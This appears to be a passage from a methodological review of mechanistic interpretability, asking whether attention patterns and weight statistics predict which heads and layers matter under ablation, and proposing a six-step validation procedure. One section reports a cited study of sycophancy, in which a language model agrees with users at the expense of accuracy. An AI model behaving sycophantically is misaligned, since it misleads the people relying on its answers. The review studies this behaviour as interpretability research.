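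Gupta and colleagues describe selectivity as necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. Their data support only the claim that it isn't sufficient. No head numbered 1 had an entropy below 0.61 in the layers examined, yet ablating one of them changed the predictions on a harder task by 0.035 standard deviations. The paper also treats heads with the same number in different layers as one head whose role changes with depth, although each layer has its own weights. One matched pair refutes the claim that selective heads always matter, but it doesn't show how strongly selectivity and importance correlate across all 54 heads.

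### A head that attention measures missed

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The study asked Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model, to play a neutral character and three characters who agree for different reasons. It computed six measures for each of 96 attention heads in six layers, including attention entropy, the share of attention on the character description, and the size of the head's output. None of the six singled out head 30.7, which ablation identified as the head most specific to sycophancy.

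However, the ablation score that singled out head 30.7 is a ratio. Jain and colleagues divided the change in the model's predictions when they zeroed the head by the change when they replaced its output with an average. For head 30.7, the ratio was between 13 and 23. They interpret a high ratio as a sign that the average can't substitute for the head. By their definition, it should mean the reverse, because using the average changed the predictions far less than zeroing the head did. Head 22.1 has the opposite problem. They describe it as a head that the average can replace, but its ratio of about 0.3 means that using the average changed the predictions roughly three times as much as zeroing did.

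Head 30.7 may therefore supply a nearly constant output that later layers depend on, which zero ablation would count as important and mean ablation would not. Some separate evidence suggests that the head matters for one kind of sycophancy. Zeroing it disrupted the model 2.34 times as much when the model played the character who seeks harmony as when it played the other two, but at least four other heads had higher ratios. Ablation found a head that the six measures missed, but it's unclear how important that head is.

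Head 26.12 is a better example of how a measure can mislead. Its attention shifted more than any other head's when the model played a sycophantic character, but removing the head barely changed the output. Jain and colleagues conclude that the shift in attention results from the model's sycophantic state rather than causing it. The effect could also be small because a backup head took over, so the ablation shows that the model can do without head 26.12, but not that the head's output normally goes unused.

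### "Regulatory" heads in a model of cells

Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Biologists have interpreted its attention from one gene to another as evidence that one regulates the other. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ranked all 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs. Kendiukhov then ablated the top-ranked heads and measured how well the model's attention identified the genes affected in 280 experiments, each of which had suppressed one gene. The measure is the probability that an affected gene scores higher than an unaffected one, so 0.5 is chance.

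| Ablated heads | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

The fall was statistically significant for 20 random heads but not for the top 50. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones.

The experiment may have been unable to produce any other result. The outcome is measured from the ablated model's attention, and the starting score of 0.704 is the one reported for layer 13. If the scores after ablation also come from layer 13, heads in layer 14 and beyond can't affect them, because those heads run afterwards. This would explain why ablating all of layer 14's heads, or the feed-forward layers from 13 to 15, gave exactly 0.704. The attention that best matches the database is mostly in late layers, whereas a random set would include more early heads,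 which can affect layer 13. The top-ranked heads matter a great deal by another measure, since Kendiukhov also reports that ablating them changed the model's output 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads.

The comparison with simple baselines is more convincing. A gene's variance across cells, which requires no model, scored 0.881. Variance, average activity and the share of cells with no detected activity together scored 0.895, and adding attention changed this by −0.0004. In a second type of cell, the simple properties scored 0.942 and attention added only 0.0001, even though attention by itself scored higher than ordinary correlation between genes (0.748 against 0.658).

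Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study had no positive control, meaning a known regulatory signal that the method should detect. Without one, it's hard to tell whether the model lacks the signal or the test can't detect it.

### How these proxies fail

Several of these proxies measure whether a component has a certain property, such as an attention pattern, a class preference or a learned singular direction, but not whether later layers depend on it.

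Other proxies fail because they track something simpler, such as size or depth. This failure is easier to miss because the proxy may correlate strongly with importance. Gene variance and layer-by-layer pruning fractions both failed this way, and a similar confusion between depth and quality produced the Simpson's paradox in comparisons of whole models. But size can be useful. In feed-forward layers, the norm usually identified the extreme row once the layer was known, so a complicated statistic that merely tracks the norm can be replaced by the norm itself.

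A good proxy can look bad if the test ignores redundancy, because ablating only one of two interchangeable heads does little. Removing both should do more damage than the sum of the separate removals. Heads 22.9 and 22.3 in the Gemma model fit this pattern. Zeroing both changed the predictions by 0.032 (in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ), more than the 0.018 sum of their separate effects. Jain and colleagues instead call heads 22.10 and 22.11 "redundant", but zeroing both had a smaller effect (0.004) than zeroing 22.11 alone (0.011). Removing a backup shouldn't reduce the damage, so those two heads more likely counteract each other, as rows 161 and 749 do in SmolLM2.

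## What a predictive claim needs to show

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a weight statistic predicts importance. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, reports no consensus even on how to judge whether an explanation of a network is complete or generalises. Several groups have published checklists for claims about circuits, however, and most of their requirements also suit weight statistics. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), for example, asks for held-out data, null baselines and stability across random seeds. Together with the mistakes in earlier studies, these checklists suggest a procedure with six steps:

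1. Fix the statistic, the type of component, the behaviour and the ablation method in advance.
2. Measure the damage from ablation twice on separate data, to find out how reliable the scores are.
3. Compare the statistic with depth, norm, parameter count, random matrices and gradient attribution.
4. Repeat the comparison within layers.
5. Test the statistic on models and architectures that played no part in choosing it.
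6. Report the errors that matter for the intended use, and the full cost.

### Fixing the claim in advance

A researcher who can choose the statistic after seeing the damage scores can try many and may find one that matches them by chance. If 30 useless, independent statistics each have a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%.

Bektursun's study of Gemma shows how much the number of measures and cut-offs tried can matter. The most damaging heads overlapped with those that attended most to matching words, and the probability of this happening by chance was 0.013 after allowing for three measures and three cut-offs. It would have been 0.0013 with only one measure and one cut-off.

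*Dependency Order*, part of Mechanistic Validity's online guide to testing circuit claims, recommends stating what numerical result would count against a claim before choosing how to measure it. The claim "spectral concentration predicts which heads matter" specifies no such result. A testable version would be that, among heads in the same layer, the leading energy fraction of the OV operator has a Spearman correlation of at least 0.3 with the rise in loss on web text when the head is mean-ablated.

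A weight statistic gives the same ranking for every task, so the choice of behaviour also limits how well it can do. If the damage scores on two tasks correlate at $r$, no single score can correlate above $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$ with both. For unrelated tasks the limit is 0.71. Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory* sets the standard that two methods should agree more about one task than either method's results agree across tasks. A weight statistic can't meet this standard because its results always agree perfectly across tasks. It can support only a claim about general importance, which requires damage scores from many kinds of text.

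Researchers must also decide how to express the damage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the fraction of performance lost:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance after ablation}}{\text{performance before ablation}}.$$

Dividing the drop in performance by the original performance can help in comparing models, but only if a score of zero means no ability. On a test with four options, an ablation that lowers accuracy from 0.75 to 0.25 reduces the model to guessing, yet the formula gives 0.67 instead of 1. With log-probabilities, the result can have the wrong sign. A fall from −0.83 to −1.24 gives −0.49, which would wrongly indicate that the ablation improved performance.

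### How many prompts the damage scores need

Noise in the damage scores limits the correlation that even a perfect statistic can reach. Mechanistic Validity cites conventional thresholds for reliability: scores below 0.5 are too noisy to use, 0.7 is acceptable, and 0.9 is enough to interpret small differences. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability $R_n$ from using $n$ times as many prompts:

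$$R_n = \frac{nR}{1+(n-1)R}.$$

If the reliability is 0.6 with 50 prompts, it should be 0.75 with 100 and 0.9 with 300. More prompts won't help if most of the variation comes from retraining the model.

### A statistic that has only found depth

Suppose a model has three layers of four heads, with these values:

| Layer | Statistic | Damage | Correlation within the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 |
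| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 5, 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10, 12, 9, 11 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 10 in each layer and 30 overall. The Spearman correlation across all 12 heads is therefore

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{12 \times 143} = 0.895,$$

while within each layer it is $1 - (6 \times 10)/(4 \times 15) = 0$. The statistic shows that later layers matter more, but nothing about which head in a layer to remove. The layer number alone does better, with a correlation of 0.946.

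Even the worst possible order within every layer would give a pooled correlation of 0.790. An ordinary significance test would not reveal this problem, because it compares the observed 0.895 with correlations from randomly ordered heads, which would almost never be that high. A better test shuffles the statistic only within layers. The shuffled correlations average 0.895, so the observed value is what random ordering within layers would produce.

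Depth can also make the damage scores look more reliable than they are. If the order within each layer changed at random with every measurement, two sets of scores would still correlate at 0.895 on average. Researchers should therefore estimate reliability within layers too. Otherwise they can't tell whether a correlation of zero means that the statistic failed or that there was nothing consistent to predict.

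Bektursun's word-matching measure is a similar case from a real model. It helped across six layers but not within layer 26, though on a different task.

Whole layers need a different test, because a model has only one layer at each depth. A researcher can compare the same layer across separately trained copies, or check whether the statistic predicts which layers matter more than their neighbours.

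### Incremental validity

A statistic has incremental validity if it improves predictions that already use simpler information. One way to measure this is to fit two nested regressions, where the second contains everything in the first plus the statistic $s$:

$$\text{damage} = a_{\text{layer}} + b\,\log(\text{norm}) + \text{error},$$

$$\text{damage} = a_{\text{layer}} + b\,\log(\text{norm}) + c\,s + \text{error}.$$

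If a regression without the statistic explains 60% of the variance in damage and adding the statistic raises this to 64%, the statistic explains a tenth of the remaining 40%. Its partial correlation with damage is therefore $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32, in absolute value.

In the example with 12 heads, the statistic alone explains 80% of the variance, which sounds impressive. But layer alone explains 89.5%, and adding the statistic leaves this figure unchanged. The partial correlation gives the same answer. With $x$ for the statistic, $y$ for damage and $z$ for layer,

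$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} = \frac{0.895 - 0.946^2}{1 - 0.946^2} = 0,$$

before rounding.

The regression above gives each layer its own constant, $a_{\text{layer}}$, because importance may not rise or fall steadily with depth. If the first and last layers mattered most, a single slope for depth could not fit that pattern, and a statistic that was high in those layers would wrongly appear to add information.

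Li ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small. The correlation between rotational share and previous-token attention fell from +0.29 to −0.21 after accounting for the simpler antisymmetric fraction. The 95% interval, from −0.51 to +0.08, includes zero, so the rotational share added no reliable information. For ablation damage, adding the rotational share raised the variance explained from 0.1% to 2.8%, but the relation was the opposite of the one expected. Adding a column of random numbers would raise the variance explained by about 0.7 percentage points on average, so it's better to measure the improvement on components left out when fitting the regression.

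Each baseline helps rule out a different explanation. Comparing a shape metric with the norm shows whether it only tracks size. Parameter count matters when matrices or layers differ in size, because removing a larger one deletes more of the model. A random matrix with the same shape, or with the same singular values (as in Li's baseline), shows how much of the statistic comes from the architecture. A researcher can also compute the statistic before training, and if it ranks the trained model's components equally well, it isn't measuring what the model learned.

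The choice of control can also change the apparent size of an effect. In Bektursun's robot task, removing head 28 lowered success 3.2 times as much as removing a head in the same layer that had a low word-matching score. The ratio was only about 1.2 when head 28 was compared with heads that had similar output norms.

Gradient attribution is a competing method rather than a confounder, so if a researcher has prompts and can compute gradients, a weight statistic needs to improve on attribution or add to it. A fair comparison should also include the ablations that could be run in the same computing time. Zhang and colleagues compared their corrections to attribution patching against this baseline. On two of three tasks, when few measurements were allowed, their learned rule for choosing which effects to measure exactly in Qwen2.5-7B's attention heads did worse than measuring the heads with the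 largest estimates.

### How many independent components a test needs

Detecting a small correlation takes many independent observations. For 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3,$$

where $r$ is the true correlation.

| True correlation | Independent components needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 |
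| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | about 29 |

These figures are for Pearson's correlation, and Spearman's needs a slightly larger sample. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads. Even if they were independent, a test would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about a third of the time, and an observed correlation of 0.1 would have a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.26. Li's weak correlations with ablation damage therefore don't rule out a slight relation.

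Heads in one model aren't independent, though. Those in the same layer read the same stream and pass their outputs to the same later layers, and removing one can change how much another matters. When both the statistic and the damage tend to be similar within layers, the effective number of heads is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_s\,\rho_d},$$

where $m$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\rho_s$ and $\rho_d$ are the shares of variance in the statistic and the damage that lie between layers. If both shares were 0.5, GPT-2 small's 144 heads would count as about 38. With 38, a test has 80% power only for correlations of about 0.44 or more.

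One remedy is to resample whole layers instead of heads when calculating intervals, as in Li's interval from −0.51 to +0.08. The resulting interval still describes only one model. Measuring every head in Llama-3-8B gives 1,024 damage scores from only one training run, so they can't be used to tell whether the relation would hold in another model.

For claims about models in general, Li treats the model as the unit of analysis, which makes small collections of models much less informative. If a statistic correlates positively with damage in all five of five independent models, a two-sided sign test gives $p = 0.0625$. Six out of six gives $p = 0.031$. Models from the same family may share data and training methods, so they don't count as fully independent. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison of 17 models. Its random ablations remove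 the same number of heads as its selected ablations, but not necessarily from the same layers, so depth could explain part of any difference between the two.

### Testing on whole models

A rule that works on unseen heads in one model may fail in another model. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) found this kind of failure in a related problem, predicting which of two image classifiers would have the larger gap between training error and test error. It tested 24 measures, many of them calculated from weight norms, on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments.

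They then judged each measure by its worst performance on any one kind of change, such as a certain increase in depth. Every measure was wrong 100% of the time for at least one kind of change. An average would have hidden this, because a measure that is right 95% of the time for nine kinds of change and never for the tenth still has an average accuracy of 85.5%.

The breakdown by type of change was more useful than the overall result. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, but all of them poorly predicted the effects of changing width and depth. A study of weight statistics should similarly report the correlation for each model, including the worst.

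In Li's results, the partial correlation between rotational share and previous-token attention varied across models. It was −0.21, +0.35 and +0.20 in the three models with learned position vectors, and reliably positive in the RoPE models. Someone who had tested only RoPE models might have expected a positive correlation in GPT-2 small too.

In a proper test, researchers choose the statistic and any cut-offs on one set of models, then apply them unchanged to another. The second set should include a different model family and, if the claim is general, a different architecture. Li's separation between position methods held when any one of the seven models was removed, so no single model produced it. But only one of the seven used ALiBi, so the evidence for that method is limited.

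Testing the claim on retrained copies of the network is also useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting which findings hold in every random seed and which hold in only some. In Bektursun's robot task, the 3.2-fold difference came from one trained agent, while the average ratio across five agents was 1.82.

### Matching the measure to the use

Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads. Removing any one of ten important heads raises the loss by 1, and removing any other head doesn't change it. A researcher can choose among three scores. The first predicts no rise in loss for any head, so its ranking is random. The second correctly identifies the ten important heads but predicts a rise of 10 for each. The third only ranks the heads, and it places 20 unimportant ones ahead of the ten.

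| Score | Important heads found in 20 ablations | Rise in loss after deleting the lowest-ranked half | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage for any head | 0.2 on average | 5 on average | 0.01 |
| Correct heads, damage ten times too large | 10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Important heads in places 21 to 30 | 0 | 0 | No prediction |

The table assumes that the effects of removing several heads add up. The first score is useless, yet it has the smallest average error because most heads do nothing. The second is excellent for finding and deleting heads, but it can't replace ablation until the researcher runs some ablations to correct its scale. The third is safe to use for deleting half the heads, but a search that uses it and is limited to 20 heads finds nothing.

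For screening, the best measure is how many ablations it takes to find the most important components, which *AtP* calls the cost of verified recall. A researcher ranks the components, ablates them from the top down, and measures the computing time needed to find the $K$ most important ones. Each false alarm adds one ablation. An important component ranked too low is worse, because finding it could require ablating every component.

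*AtP* also describes how to put an upper confidence bound on the effects of components that screening has missed. The researcher replaces the activations of random subsets of the remaining components, then compares the effects of subsets with and without each one. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up. Researchers could apply the same check to a weight-based shortlist.

A common alternative is the AUROC, the probability that a random important component ranks above a random unimportant one. It can be misleading when few components matter. Suppose 12 of 144 heads are important, and a ranking puts 13 unimportant heads first, followed by the 12 important ones. The AUROC is 0.90, but none of the top 12 heads is important. Mechanistic Validity recommends also reporting the area under the precision–recall curve in such cases. Its example is an AUROC of 0.9 with a precision below 0.1 for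 a circuit of this size. But choosing heads at random would give a precision of about 0.08, so precision that low would require a very poor cut-off.

For compression, the relevant result is the loss after deleting all the selected components together. Even exact single-head ablation scores can select a poor group if some of the deleted heads were backups for one another. Researchers should compare methods at the same amount of pruning, and after fine-tuning if the final model will be fine-tuned.

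A statistic can replace ablation only if it predicts how much damage ablating each component does. Its average error should be well below that of predicting the same damage for every component, and components with a predicted rise in loss of 0.1 should show a rise of about 0.1 on average. The researcher should also report errors separately for the components whose ablation does the most damage, since the many components whose ablation does little can dominate the average.

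Better predictions don't always improve screening. When Zhang and colleagues corrected attribution patching on individual prompts in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time for extra measurements. But both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction made little difference in finding them.

Where their correction of average effects helped, they estimate that it would have to be used on 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as it required, including the measurements needed to fit it. For one combination of model and task, the correction raised the error by 52%. A weight statistic should be assessed the same way. If a researcher has to ablate 200 heads in every new model to set its scale, the method is no longer data-free, and the computation it requires includes those 200 ablations.

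### Prediction and causation

A statistic can predict importance without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. The machine classifies an input $x$ by the sign of $w^{\top}x$, so doubling every weight in $w$ doesn't change its answers. But training finds the shortest $w$ for which every example satisfies $y\,w^{\top}x \ge 1$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example is then $1/\|w\|$, so the norm of the trained weights predicts this distance even though rescaling them wouldn't change it.

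A small norm can therefore predict good performance on new data, because it indicates well-separated classes. But shrinking $w$ after training wouldn't improve performance. The norm results from the data and the training method, and it predicts performance only when $w$ comes from that method.

The norm of an attention head's query matrix could predict the head's importance if training enlarges the norm in heads that the model relies on. Rescaling the query and key matrices without changing the model's behaviour would show that the norm doesn't cause importance, but the norm could still predict importance in ordinary trained models. Researchers who claim this should specify which training methods and later changes to the weights their claim covers.

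Editing a matrix's spectrum tests whether the model depends on certain directions, but not whether matrices with more concentrated spectra matter more. For example, if deleting the largest singular values of any one matrix raised the loss by 1, regardless of the matrix's leading energy fraction, the effect would be causal and consistent, but that fraction would have no correlation with the damage.

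The difference between prediction and causation matters most when someone plans to act on the statistic. A predictive statistic is enough for an engineer choosing which heads to test. But an engineer might instead add a penalty during training to change the statistic, hoping to make heads easier to remove. That requires causal evidence, because the penalty might change the statistic while the model learns the same behaviour in another way, as Li's small models did.

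Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that any paper making a causal claim should state its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. For example, researchers who replace a component's activation assume that the change doesn't activate a dormant backup. The evidence that researchers neglect such assumptions is limited. Neither of Lin and Liu's audits found a section devoted to them, but one person coded the ten papers in the first audit, and the coders in the second saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details of 30 papers. But the proposal doesn't depend on those counts, because backup heads are a known problem for ablation.

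### When a weaker claim is enough

Many studies don't need a predictive claim. A researcher who only wants to know how training changes the spectra of attention heads needs a suitable random baseline but no ablation, and should avoid the word "important".

Using a statistic to screen components requires more evidence, but still much less than using it to replace ablation. Ranking by the statistic has to place important components earlier than ranking by layer number or norm, or choosing at random from the same layers, and the researcher needs some estimate of what the screen misses. A statistic that only tracks depth fails this test. One that places eight of the ten most important heads in the first 50 out of 1,000 may be very useful, even if its overall correlation with ablation damage is weak.

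When a model is too large to compute gradients for, the statistic could also replace attribution patching as the first step in a process like Zhang and Wang's, as long as the later steps measure behaviour directly.

Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* recommends stating which kinds of evidence are missing instead of using strong evidence of one kind as a substitute for another. By its criteria, no published circuit claim has yet passed every test. A paper on weight statistics could follow this recommendation by writing, for example, "The score finds important heads faster than norm does in two GPT-2 models; we have not tested other architectures or estimated effect sizes."
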